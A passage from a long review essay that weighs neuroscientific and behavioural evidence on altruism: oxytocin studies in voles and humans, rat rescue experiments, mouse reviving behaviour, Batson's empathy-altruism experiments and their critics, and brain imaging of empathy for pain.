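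The psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed the second theory in *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013). She modelled it on the way a mother rat retrieves pups that have strayed from the nest. In a 1969 experiment, mother rats pressed a bar that delivered a pup, carried the pup to the nest and returned to press again, in one case hundreds of times in three hours. A female who has never given birth usually avoids pups at first, but the hormones of late pregnancy, or several days of exposure to pups, make her more inclined to approach them. The brain system for approaching pups runs from the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, to the dopamine system and the nucleus accumbens, a deep forebrain structure important for reward.

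Preston argues that people inherited this arrangement, and that it makes them respond quickly when someone is vulnerable, visibly distressed and in immediate need of help they know how to give. If the situation is frightening or they do not know what to do, the avoidance system dominates and they stand by. This theory fits a person who jumps into a canal after a drowning child better than it fits David's long-planned donation to someone he never met. It still gives researchers a reason to examine the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey in kidney donors, because both help control care of the young in other mammals.

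The two theories make different predictions about strangers. For Churchland, care extends to others mainly through attachment, which a helper does not have to a stranger. For Preston, the victim's condition triggers the response, so a helpless stranger could prompt it as well as a friend could. Animals show both patterns. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, point out that a mother rat will gather any neglected pup into her nest, while a ewe lets only her own lamb suckle. Most of Churchland's animal evidence is of selective care, like the ewe's. The examples of self-sacrifice that Churchland (2019) mentions in *Why Mammalian Brains are Geared Toward Kindness*, from wolves, marmosets, dolphins and rodents, all involve close kin or companions to whom the animal is attached.

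### Oxytocin and the bonds of prairie voles

The evidence linking oxytocin to maternal care is weaker than the sheep example suggests. According to Leng and colleagues, the injections worked only in females first primed with oestrogen, and the dose that worked in rats was larger than the brain's total oxytocin content. Mice with no oxytocin still appear to mother their pups normally, though they cannot release milk.

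Most of the evidence that oxytocin matters for adult relationships comes from prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Researchers usually measure this bond with a partner preference test, in which they tether the partner at one end of an enclosure and a stranger at the other, then record which one the vole huddles with. In the 1990s Thomas Insel and others found that infusing oxytocin into a female's brain made her form a preference for a male without mating with him, and that a drug blocking the oxytocin receptor could prevent the preference that mating normally produces. The related montane vole, which does not form such preferences, has its oxytocin receptors in different parts of the brain. For about 25 years, most researchers took these results to show that prairie voles need oxytocin to form a bond.

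Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to breed three separate lines of voles without a working oxytocin receptor. They confirmed that a chemical that normally binds to the receptor no longer did so. After a week with a mate, males and females of all three lines spent more time huddling with the mate than with a stranger, as normal voles did. In one line, they compared 21 males and 21 females without the receptor with 25 normal males and 19 normal females. Voles without the receptor also cared for their pups, but the mothers raised fewer and lighter young than normal mothers, perhaps because they released less milk.

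The drug and genetic results can both be right. The drugs may have acted on other receptors too. Oxytocin can also act through a receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone, and that receptor may have partly compensated for the missing one. A vole that lacks the oxytocin receptor from conception can also compensate as it develops, while a drug blocks the receptor in an adult brain that developed relying on it. Berendzen and Manoli (2022), in *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, describe a clear example in zebrafish. Reducing the activity of certain genes causes severe defects in the blood vessels, but fish born without those genes look normal. Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs of compensation in the voles' hormones and found none, though they could not rule out subtler changes.

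In later experiments, the receptor affected how fast a bond formed and how exclusive it was. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, tested voles after shorter periods together. Normal females preferred their partner after only 6 hours, and normal males after 5 days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at these times, but the females behaved like normal females after 1 day and the males like normal males after 7 days. Even after bonding, females without the receptor were friendlier than normal females towards an unfamiliar male.

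Friendships between voles of the same sex depend on the oxytocin receptor more than pair bonds do. *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (2025) describes experiments with the same genetically altered voles. As Sanders reported for the University of California, normal voles prefer a companion to a stranger after about 24 hours together, but voles without the receptor took up to a week. When established companions were put into connected rooms with other voles, normal voles stayed near the animal they knew before they began to mix, while the altered voles mixed with everyone immediately. In a third test, normal females pressed a lever more to reach a friend than a stranger, but females without the receptor pressed about equally for both. They still worked harder for a mate than for a stranger. They were also less aggressive towards strangers and avoided them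 less.

Annaliese Beery, who led the work, concluded that oxytocin affects whom voles are social with more than how social they are. In The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, Zoe Donaldson, a neuroscientist who was not involved, cautions that the voles lacked the oxytocin receptor from birth, so nobody knows how far their brains had adapted to its absence.

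These results fit poorly with the step in Churchland's theory that extends care to strangers. In an intact vole, oxytocin helps form strong attachments but also helps exclude others, and the voles without the receptor treated strangers most like friends. Their willingness to sit beside strangers doesn't show that they cared about them, since sitting there required no sacrifice and the tests gave them no chance to help. But if oxytocin works similarly in humans, it explains devotion to family and friends better than it explains a gift to an unknown patient. Something else would have to weaken the preference for familiar individuals or extend it to strangers.

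### Oxytocin and trust in humans

A famous experiment had seemed to show that oxytocin directly improves how people treat strangers. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2005), men inhaled either oxytocin or a placebo and then played a trust game. An investor decides how much of a sum to send to an anonymous trustee, the experimenters triple it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 13 (45 per cent) sent everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 (21 per cent) given the placebo. Oxytocin made no difference when a random mechanism replaced the trustee, so it did not simply make the men more willing to take risks.

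The effect therefore rested on a difference of seven people. Leng and colleagues report that by 2015 six studies had failed to replicate it. Defenders could reply that those studies had changed an important detail, because in the original experiment investors and trustees briefly met as a group before playing. A team that included Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 study, then registered a plan for a larger replication before collecting any data. The experiment had 321 participants, included a condition with this brief contact, and was designed to have a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting the expected effect. In 2020 the team reported no effect of oxytocin on trust in that condition and concluded that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". In *Oxytocin and Trust*, a commentary on the work, Declerck, Boone and colleagues recommended more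 detailed research on which situations and cues trigger oxytocin-related brain activity.

Oxytocin may still increase trust in some people. When the team later explored its data, it found a hint that oxytocin raised trust in people who were generally distrustful and had had no contact with the trustee. Such hints often arise by chance when researchers search data after the fact, so Vogt, Bengart and colleagues tested this one in a new preregistered study of 359 distrustful men, *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. The men who received oxytocin showed roughly 15 per cent more trust. The University of Zurich, Fehr's own university, presented the result in 2026 as robust evidence for this group of men. The new study is much better evidence than the 2005 one, but Fehr and Carolyn Declerck, who led the 2020 replication, co-wrote it, and no independent team has repeated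 it yet. The result also doesn't cover women or men who are already trusting.

It is also unclear how an oxytocin nasal spray works. Churchland herself warned in her address that oxytocin does not easily pass from the blood into the brain and breaks down quickly. Leng and colleagues add that a spray raises oxytocin in the blood far above natural levels, so a change in brain activity could be a reaction to effects elsewhere in the body. In an earlier review, Churchland and the psychologist Piotr Winkielman asked whether all of oxytocin's social effects might come from reduced anxiety. Reduced anxiety might well make people more trusting without making them care more about others.

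Even if oxytocin reliably affected trust, we would learn little about altruism from that, because an investor in the trust game hopes to get his money back with a profit. Experiments on generosity would be more relevant, but Leng and colleagues found the most influential human evidence for oxytocin's social effects generally weak.

### Rats that free trapped companions

The vole experiments measured whom an animal wants to be near, but not whether it will help. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason tested whether rats would free a trapped companion. They housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then shut one rat of each pair in a narrow plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let the other roam around it. The tube's door opened only from the outside. Nobody trained the free rats to open it or rewarded them for doing so. Over 12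 daily sessions, 23 of 30 learned to open the door and then did so regularly, compared with 5 of 40 in control groups, where the tube was empty or contained a toy rat.

Curiosity about the tube cannot explain this difference, because the control rats also had a tube to explore. A desire for company is harder to rule out, but when Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the equipment so that the door released the trapped rat into a separate arena, free rats kept opening it. When the researchers put chocolate in a second tube, the free rats opened both tubes and usually left some chocolate for the other rat, although a rat on its own would eat all of it. This suggests that the rats valued freeing a companion even when they could pursue a treat instead.

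Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied in *Desire for Social Contact, Not Empathy, May Explain "Rescue" Behavior in Rats* (2014). They began with the version that allowed no contact afterwards, because a rat that has already learned that opening the door brings company may keep opening it out of habit when it no longer does. In this version, rats did not learn to free their companions in the same way. Opening the door became attractive when it led to contact. On this reading, a free rat opens the door to get company, and the other rat's escape is a side effect.

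Other experiments make it unlikely that contact is the whole explanation. Nobuya Sato and colleagues, in *Rats Demonstrate Helping Behavior Toward a Soaked Conspecific* (2015), put one rat in a pool of water, which rats dislike, next to a dry compartment where its cage-mate could open a door for it. The cage-mates learned to open the door, but showed little interest in opening it when there was no water, although this would have brought the same company. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned faster. Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel, in *Rats Display Empathic Behavior Independent of the Opportunity for Social Interaction* (2020), found that rats would also pull a chain to free a soaked companion into a compartment the helper could not enter. The companion's distress therefore matters, but the helper may be acting to end its own discomfort at that distress.

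In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave free rats midazolam, a tranquilliser, to test whether helping depends on the helper's stress. The drugged rats mostly failed to free their trapped companions but still opened a tube containing chocolate, so they were not too sleepy or clumsy to work the door. This suggests that a rat has to be somewhat upset to help, but it may be concerned for its companion or only want its own distress to stop. The rat could sometimes move away from the tube to the edge of the arena, but smells and calls would still reach it there, so leaving is a poor test of its motive. Psychologists have tried to separate the same two motives in people by making escape easy or hard.

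### Which strangers rats will help

In *Pro-Social Behavior in Rats Is Modulated by Social Experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues replaced the trapped cage-mate with a stranger. White laboratory rats freed strangers of their own strain about as readily as they freed cage-mates, but they did not usually free strangers of a black-and-white strain. White rats that had lived with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, however, also freed black-and-white strangers.

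The researchers then gave newborn white rats to black-and-white mothers, so the pups grew up without seeing their own strain. As adults, these rats helped black-and-white strangers but not white ones. This rules out the simplest genetic explanation, a green-beard effect in which rats recognise and help others that look like themselves. Rats learn which kind of animal to help from those they live with.

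A 2021 follow-up, *Neural Correlates of Ingroup Bias for Prosociality in Rats*, compared brain activity during the two kinds of test. Several regions associated with empathy in people, including the anterior insula, were active whichever strain was trapped. The nucleus accumbens was more active when the trapped rat was from a strain the free rat would help. The evidence is only correlational, but it fits the idea that a rat can register the distress of an unfamiliar animal without being motivated to act on it.

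These experiments give Churchland's account some support that the vole research does not. They show that attachment to one individual can lead a rat to help strangers that resemble that individual, which is a possible route from helping friends to helping a wider group. But the rat still discriminates, and a person who extended concern only in this way would help just those strangers who resembled people they already knew. A kidney donor who accepts any recipient, without being told who it will be, is not choosing by resemblance.

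### Mice that revive unconscious companions

Three groups reported in 2025 that mice react strongly to a companion that cannot move or respond. Wenjian Sun and colleagues, in *Reviving-Like Prosocial Behavior in Response to Unconscious or Dead Conspecifics in Rodents*, put a mouse in a cage with an anaesthetised partner. The mouse sniffed and groomed its partner, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. Pulling the tongue helped to open the airway, and the partner woke sooner than it would have alone. When the experimenters placed a small object in the partner's mouth, the mouse usually removed it. The biting and pulling began only after the partner had been unresponsive for some time and stopped once it moved again. Both were more common between familiar mice than between strangers.

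Each group looked for the circuits responsible:

- **Oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus.** Sun and colleagues found that these neurons responded differently to unconscious and active partners. Silencing them, or blocking oxytocin's action, reduced the reviving behaviour.
- **The medial amygdala.** Fangmiao Sun, Ye Emily Wu and Weizhe Hong, in *A Neural Basis for Prosocial Behavior Toward Unresponsive Individuals*, found that activity there distinguished an unresponsive mouse from one that was awake but stressed. It also drove the grooming of the unresponsive mouse's head, which helped it to recover.
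- **A pathway from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens.** Peng Cao and colleagues, in *Rescue-Like Behavior in a Bystander Mouse Toward Anesthetized Conspecifics Promotes Arousal via a Tongue-Brain Connection*, linked this pathway to tongue-pulling by the bystander. In the unconscious mouse, touch signals from the tongue reached a centre in the brainstem that promotes wakefulness. Blocking that route removed the benefit.

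Because these manipulations changed the behaviour, they are stronger evidence than the brain activity recorded in the rats. They also indicate that oxytocin plays a role in a behaviour closer to helping than huddling is. But the first group, like the early vole researchers, intervened in adult animals, so its result does not show that a mouse born without the oxytocin receptor would be unable to revive a companion.

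The benefit to the unconscious mouse does not show what the other mouse was trying to achieve. A mouse that was merely curious about a motionless companion would sniff and handle it, and one that wanted a response would try harder until it got one. Both would stop when the companion woke. Removing an object from the mouth is harder to explain this way, and Sun and colleagues also found that mice did not remove objects placed elsewhere, such as in the rectum. Still, an inherited routine of clearing the mouth and tugging the tongue could save lives without the mouse knowing that its companion was in danger, so the mouse need not be a psychological altruist. Parents of many species care for newborns through routines of this sort, which is what Preston's theory would predict.

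### Richards's objection

Robert Richards, a historian of science and philosopher at the University of Chicago, objects that even if oxytocin does everything Churchland's theory requires of it in rats, voles and people, the moral part would still be unexplained. Oxytocin does not seem to determine whether someone posts a cheque to Oxfam. The donor will never see the distant, starving people her money would feed, and she may feel no particular warmth when she gives. A neighbour whose brain also makes oxytocin might throw the same appeal away.

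Churchland's best reply is that she never claimed oxytocin directly explains an act like posting the cheque. She told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that the neurobiology of attachment describes "the platform, and only the platform" for human morality. Clipsham, reporting on one of her talks, wrote that she acknowledged caring of this kind is not yet "real morality". Posting the cheque depends on the later stages of her theory. The donor grew up among people who approved of giving, learned to feel uncomfortable about ignoring an appeal, and can imagine what the money will do. Oxytocin enters much earlier, in explaining why other people's approval and suffering came to matter to the donor at all.

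This answers the charge that the theory confuses bonding with morality, but it means that most of the explanation for helping strangers must come from something other than oxytocin. If the donor and her neighbour share the platform, the difference between them must come from what each has learned, how each reasons, or some other difference in their brains. Churchland's account of learning does not by itself predict generosity to outsiders either, since approval can teach a child to shun strangers as easily as to feed them. Similarly, the same learning that led the rats raised by mothers of another strain to help some rats also led them to leave others in the tube.

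## Behavioural experiments: is the helper's aim really the other person?

A rat that opens a tube to free its companion may care about the companion or may only want to stop feeling upset. Researchers can ask people why they help, but an egoist will reply that people don't know their own deepest motives. From the early 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his collaborators tried to get round this problem by changing what helpers stood to gain and observing what they did.

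Batson and Shaw's central claim in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) is the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic concern for someone produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Few dispute that concern and helping go together. A 1987 meta-analysis by Nancy Eisenberg and Paul Miller found a positive correlation across studies that measured empathy in several ways. But egoists can explain the correlation too. Concern may be unpleasant, so people help to get rid of it, or people may feel it most when refusing to help would bring the most blame or helping would bring the most satisfaction.

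Batson's method tests whether people help others only as a means to an egoistic end. Someone who helps a crying stranger only to end his own discomfort could also end it by going home, which would do nothing for the stranger. So for each egoistic motive, an experimenter can offer an easier way to satisfy it and see whether people who feel concern still help. People who feel little concern serve as a comparison. If they take the easier way, this suggests that it was a real alternative to helping.

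### The Elaine experiment

Batson's best-known experiment appeared in 1981. Forty-four female students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she did a task. Elaine was an actor on a recording. After the second trial, she told the assistant that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. The assistant suggested that the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would.

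The experimenters varied how easily the observer could escape. Some observers learned that if they refused to help, they would have to watch eight more trials, while others were free to go. The experimenters also varied the observers' concern for Elaine by showing them a questionnaire about values and interests that she had supposedly filled in. For half of the observers, Elaine's answers were very similar to those they had given some weeks earlier, and for the other half they were very different. Batson relied on earlier work by Dennis Krebs, who had found that people react more strongly to the pain of someone similar to themselves and are more willing to make some sacrifice to help that person.

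The table gives the share of observers in each condition who agreed to take the shocks.

| | Elaine dissimilar (low concern) | Elaine similar (high concern) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

Observers who felt little for Elaine behaved as egoism would predict. Most took her place when they would otherwise have had to watch her suffer eight more times, and most left when they could. If concern were just a stronger form of the same discomfort, the observers who felt it should also have left when leaving was easy, but 10 out of 11 agreed to take the shocks.

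Each condition had only eleven people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments with a second way of varying escape and a different person in need. The pattern changed only when observers expected shocks that were "clearly painful but not harmful". Then even those who reported a lot of concern tended to leave if they could. Batson's hypothesis allows for this, since a person can want to help Elaine and want to avoid pain even more. But if a few painful shocks can outweigh the concern that a questionnaire produces, that degree of concern is unlikely to be enough to make someone accept major surgery for a patient they will never meet.

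Another gap in the argument is that leaving the room ends the bad feeling only for someone who can then stop thinking about Elaine. The philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder developed this objection from a suggestion by earlier critics. Someone who walked away from his own mother in grave distress would not expect to feel fine afterwards. Perhaps observers who felt concern for Elaine expected the thought of her to keep troubling them, while the others expected to forget her. Helping would then have been the only effective relief for the concerned observers, whether or not they could leave. On that assumption, egoism predicts the same results as altruism.

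Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this explanation in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could escape psychologically, by putting the person in need out of their minds. Greater concern was still associated with more helping when participants expected this to be easy. The result counts against the explanation in situations like Batson's, but it is less informative about a bystander who watches someone drown, since no experimenter could persuade him that he would soon forget it.

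### Fear of blame, self-reward and low mood

In 1986, Jim Fultz, Batson and others tested whether people help because they fear blame. Participants read notes from Janet, a lonely new student hoping to find a friend. To lower concern, the researchers told some participants to be objective and attend to Janet's writing technique. They told the rest to imagine how she felt. Participants then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her. In the private condition, the notes and replies went into sealed envelopes, and Janet would never know that anyone had asked them. In the public condition, the experimenter read the notes too, and Janet would learn of a refusal.

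Participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time in both the private and the public condition. If concern led to helping only because people feared being judged for ignoring someone they felt for, concern should have made little difference in private.

Batson's team tested self-reward and mood repair on the same principle. People who help in order to feel proud should be less pleased if the problem goes away without them. In a 1988 experiment, people who felt concern were about as pleased when the other person escaped shocks by luck as when they had prevented the shocks themselves. Someone who helps to cheer himself up has less reason to help if something else is about to cheer him up. In 1989, the researchers told some participants that they would soon watch a film that would improve their mood, and those who felt concern still helped. John Dovidio and colleagues found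 similar evidence by having participants take the perspective of a young woman with two problems, focusing on one of them. This made participants more willing to help with that problem but not with the other, although helping with either could have brought pride or a better mood.

Each of these experiments rules out one egoistic motive in one situation. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues pointed out that different egoistic motives could operate in different situations. People might help Elaine to avoid sadness and Janet to avoid guilt, and experiments that tested for guilt with Elaine and sadness with Janet would miss both. The objection has some force, but the egoist must then assume that another selfish motive takes over whenever an experimenter removes the one under test, which would be a convenient coincidence. By 1997, Cialdini, who had defended the mood explanation,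 accepted that Batson had produced credible evidence of selflessness.

The list of motives may also be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe in a God who rewards and punishes, and some may think He especially expects them to help those they feel for. A sealed envelope hides a refusal from Janet and the professor but not from an all-knowing God, so Batson's experiments do not rule out a wish to avoid divine punishment. Researchers could test this by comparing believers with non-believers.

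### What recent replications have found

Most of the original experiments were small, and many findings from small psychology studies have since failed to replicate. In 2018, William McAuliffe and others ran a much larger preregistered online study, with 680 participants, and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping.

A direct replication of the Janet experiment had more mixed results. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) tested 280 undergraduates, including men, whereas the original participants were all women. Students who reported more concern offered more help. But neither the instruction to imagine the other student's feelings nor the prospect of being judged significantly affected how much they offered.

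So the 2024 study supports only part of the earlier conclusion. Public exposure did not increase helping, which counts against fear of blame as the motive, but the study did not reproduce the evidence that asking people to take someone's perspective makes them help more. The correlation between reported concern and helping is no substitute for that evidence, because people who feel more concern may differ in other ways that make them helpful. The instructions raised reported concern only modestly, so any effect on helping may have been too small to detect. The encyclopedia's review cites the 1986 and 2018 studies but does not discuss this replication, so its account of the evidence on blame is somewhat too favourable to Batson.

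The instructions may also work differently from how experimenters had assumed. In a typical study, as described in *Empathy* (McCullough, 2019), a participant meets a stranger with a personal difficulty, and the experimenter asks her to concentrate either on how that person feels or on how she would feel in the same position. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) combined experiments of this kind to test whether such instructions raise concern or whether instructions to stay objective lower it. Participants told to stay objective felt less concern than those given no instructions, while those told to imagine the other person's feelings, or their own in that position, did not feel significantly more.

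This suggests that many people feel concern for a stranger in need unprompted, and that experimenters have mainly been suppressing it in the comparison group. Batson's argument still works, since it requires only a difference in concern between the two groups. But if so, the experiments give less reason to think that asking people to imagine a stranger's feelings will make them more generous than they already are. McAuliffe worked on all three studies, so replications by other teams would be valuable.

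### Does empathy merge self and other?

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues raised a later objection that does not depend on finding another selfish reward. They argued that closeness and perspective-taking lead people to see part of themselves in someone else, so helping that person would partly be helping themselves. If a friend stubs her toe, a man feels no pain in his own toe, but he may wince because someone with whom he shares an identity is hurt. Cialdini and colleagues called such help "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic, because they thought the contrast between selfish and selfless loses its meaning when self and other overlap.

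In the first of their three studies, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They imagined that this person had just been evicted, and they chose how much they would do to help, from nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. They then rated their concern. To measure "oneness", the researchers asked them to pick the pair of overlapping circles that best represented the relationship and to say how readily they would use the word "we".

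Concern predicted willingness to help, even after the researchers took distress and sadness into account. Once they also took oneness into account, concern was no longer a significant predictor. With the other measures held constant, concern explained 0.36 per cent of the variation in helping, compared with 30 per cent for oneness. The other two studies showed the same pattern with different needs: the person had died and left two children without a home, or needed help to make a phone call. In the third study, the pattern held even among students who had thought of a near stranger.

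These results are consistent, but the students only imagined helping, and they said how much they would do before they rated their concern. The measure of oneness is also hard to interpret, since a student may choose heavily overlapping circles for her brother simply because they are close. Batson's team replied the same year with two experiments designed to avoid what they saw as methodological flaws in Cialdini's studies. Concern again clearly contributed to helping.

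More fundamentally, overlapping circles do not show that helpers confuse themselves with the person they help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being similar to someone from being the same person. If Sophia saves at 30 for her own retirement at 70, she acts egoistically, however much her tastes will change, because she will be the one who benefits. If she instead gives the money to a woman with identical tastes, someone else benefits. Cialdini could reduce empathic helping to self-interest only if helpers believed they literally were the person they help. The philosopher Joshua May notes that someone who believed he existed in two separate bodies would be deluded.

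A weaker version of the objection is that the helper's desire still refers to herself, because she wants someone connected with her to be well. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, argues that whether a desire is selfish depends on its "essential beneficiary", the person who must benefit for it to be satisfied, and not on whether it refers to oneself. In one of his examples, Nate sees a car flip over and wants to be the one who helps Brenda, the woman trapped underneath. His desire refers to himself, but it can be satisfied only if Brenda benefits, and he need not benefit at all. In another, Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and does not care whether she likes it. His desire refers to Lisa, but only he has to benefit for it to be satisfied.

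Stich, Doris and Roedder are less sure that cases like Nate's have a clear answer. They think a desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering is hard to classify, and conclude that "egoism" and "altruism" are both somewhat vague. One way to clarify the case is to ask how Nate would feel if another driver reached Brenda first. If he would be relieved, he probably wanted her welfare, but if he would be disappointed, he also wanted a part in the rescue for himself.

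May's test also weakens what remains of Cialdini's argument. A student may want to help an evicted classmate because she thinks of herself and him as "we". But she wants him to have somewhere to live, and no improvement in her own life would satisfy that desire. Her desire would therefore be altruistic even if a feeling of oneness caused it.

### Motives that are neither egoistic nor altruistic

In 2011, Batson tentatively concluded that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for all his results, which left the empathy-altruism hypothesis. He invoked Sherlock Holmes's principle that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true. But ruling out every egoistic explanation would still leave possible motives that are neither self-interested nor altruistic.

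Batson described one kind, which he called principlism. Someone might help Elaine because fairness requires it, with the ultimate aim of upholding the principle. Batson thought there was no clear evidence for or against such motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people may have ultimate desires to follow any norm of their culture, moral or not. Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire at all. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett have proposed that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping has brought them rewards before, or through an inherited response that benefited their ancestors.

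Some of these alternatives fit the experiments better than others. Habit is a poor explanation for volunteering to take a stranger's electric shocks, which few people have done before. A norm of helping those in need applies to Elaine whether or not she shares the observer's interests, so it does not explain why similarity made such a difference when escape was easy. To explain that, the norm would have to be one of helping people one feels for, or people like oneself. The observers may have been following such a norm, but nobody has shown that they were.

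Moral principles may matter more outside Batson's experiments. McCauley and colleagues also measured how strongly students agreed that people should help those in need, a belief they call the principle of care. Students who agreed more strongly offered more time, even when nobody would know their decision. McCauley and colleagues took this as evidence of genuine concern, but a student who wanted above all to live up to her principles would have made the same offer. Law (2026) found that empathy and reasoning independently predicted altruism beyond people's own circles, in research that included 65 people who had donated organs to strangers.

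The encyclopedia concludes that Batson has made a strong case against many forms of egoism but has not shown that altruism exists. It also suggests that he made more progress in four decades than philosophers relying on argument and anecdote had made in two thousand years. For the people in his experiments who felt concern, a desire for the other person's welfare is a simpler explanation than a separate selfish motive for each test. The case for altruism is weaker when the helper feels little concern, since duty is then a plausible alternative explanation.

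### Toddlers who help without being asked

Very young children are less likely than students to be managing their reputations or following philosophical principles. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that children of about 18 months would help an adult without being asked, for example by crossing the room to pick up a clothespin the experimenter had dropped. They helped even when this meant leaving a new toy or getting past an obstacle, and later work found that young children also helped without a parent present.

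Nobody rewarded the children for helping. In a 2008 study of 20-month-olds, Warneken and Tomasello found evidence that material rewards weakened the tendency to help. If the children had been helping only for a reward, one would expect rewards to keep them helping. Chimpanzees also help spontaneously to a limited extent, which suggests that this tendency may be older than our species.

These experiments do much less than Batson's to separate motives. By 18 months, a child may already have received many smiles and thanks for handing things to adults, and could be hoping for more. Children usually don't manage their reputations in sophisticated ways until later, but they can want a smile well before then. A child may also simply enjoy joining in with what an adult is doing. The experimenter is not a relative, but picking up a dropped object for a friendly adult is very different from making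 a sacrifice for someone unseen.

The toddler studies show that children can help an unfamiliar person before they develop moral reasoning or understand charity. To find out whether the child wants the adult to succeed, an experimenter could let someone else pick up the clothespin first and see whether the child is satisfied.

### Is a desire learned through reward less altruistic?

If some of these children learned to help through praise but now simply want other people to be all right, Piccinini and Schulz would call their altruism "non-classical", because learning from reward, which even sea slugs can do, evolved for the learner's own benefit. They think this origin leaves an egoistic taint that an innate concern for unrelated people would not have.

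To test this view, suppose two women each send an anonymous gift to a stranger. Ana wants other people to do well because her parents praised her kindness when she was a child, while Beth was born with the same desire. Both would still send the gift if they knew it would bring them no praise, pleasure or relief. Batson's experiments could not tell them apart, because they differ only in how they acquired the desire, and praise is no longer part of what Ana wants. Similarly, a child may learn arithmetic to win gold stars, but the stars need not be why she later believes that seven eights are 56.

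Piccinini and Schulz's category also groups together people whom Batson's experiments were designed to separate. They count even an instrumental desire for someone's welfare as non-classically altruistic, so they put a donor who wants a patient to live only because the success will bring him applause in the same category as Ana. Yet he would lose interest in the patient if he could get the applause more easily. The difference between Ana and this donor matters more to the question of whether the helper's aim is really the other person than the difference between Ana and Beth does.

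The origin of a desire could still help predict how long it will last. Ana's concern might fade if people began punishing her for kindness, and researchers could test whether learned concern is less durable than innate concern. But a desire that might fade in ten years can still be a desire for another person's good today. Similarly, activity in the brain's reward system when people give might show how they learned to care, or that they are pleased to have helped, without showing that they gave for the pleasure.

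## Brain imaging of empathy and giving

Batson had to infer people's motives from what they did when he changed the rewards. Brain scans seemed to offer more direct evidence, and perhaps a way to tell apart two people who make the same gift for different reasons. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* (Orui, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies published up to the end of 2024 on brain or bodily responses linked to altruistic motivation, 32 of which used functional MRI.

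### What people do in the scanner

People in a scanner have to keep still and can do little more than watch a screen and press buttons, so most experimenters ask them to divide money. They may play a dictator game, or decide whether to give up part of a sum provided by the experimenters to each of a series of charities. Money was at least part of the cost in 39 of the 45 studies Orui and colleagues reviewed. A few researchers have asked people to give time or effort, or to accept pain so that someone else would suffer less.

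Participants in these studies gave up far less than a kidney or a life. In *Human Fronto-Mesolimbic Networks Guide Decisions about Charitable Donation*, Moll, Krueger and colleagues (2006) offered each participant up to $128, and participants gave up an average of $51. In *The Cultivation of Pure Altruism via Gratitude*, a 2017 experiment, the bonus was $20 and no transfer exceeded $15. One team simulated a life-threatening emergency, but nobody was in danger. Militants rated their willingness to die for a cause while in a scanner, but they did not have to act on their answers. David's decision took most of a year and ended in surgery. Pressing a button to give a food bank $5 may involve some of the same brain processes, but we can't assume that it does.

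### Sharing another person's pain

In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while each woman's partner sat in the same room. Sometimes the woman received a painful shock, and sometimes she saw a signal that her partner was receiving one. Her anterior insula and part of her anterior cingulate cortex became more active in both cases, but several regions that process the physical sensation of pain responded only to her own shocks. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires responded more strongly to their partners' pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves sharing the unpleasantness of another's pain without the bodily sensation.

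Later research supports the finding about the insula and cingulate but not such a clear division. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, a 2018 meta-analysis, found both regions active across studies of empathy for pain. Both were also active when people saw others in distress without pain, so they are not specific to pain. A sensory area also responded to other people's pain, perhaps because many experimenters show close-up pictures of injuries, while Singer's volunteers saw only a signal.

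Two experiences can also activate the same part of the brain through different processes, since different neurons in the same small cube of tissue may respond to different things. In 2016, Anjali Krishnan and colleagues looked at patterns of activity across many cubes and found that the pattern tracking people's own pain did not track their response to pictures of other people being hurt.

Singer's volunteers watched someone they loved. In 2010, Grit Hein, Singer, Batson and others tested how the response changes with the victim's group. Football fans saw a fan of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks, and could then choose to take some of the pain themselves. Their anterior insula responded less strongly to a rival's pain than to a fellow fan's. The strength of the insula response to a fellow fan's pain best predicted helping him. For rivals, the best predictor was activity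 in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Fans with more activity there helped less and tended to have a more negative opinion of the rival.

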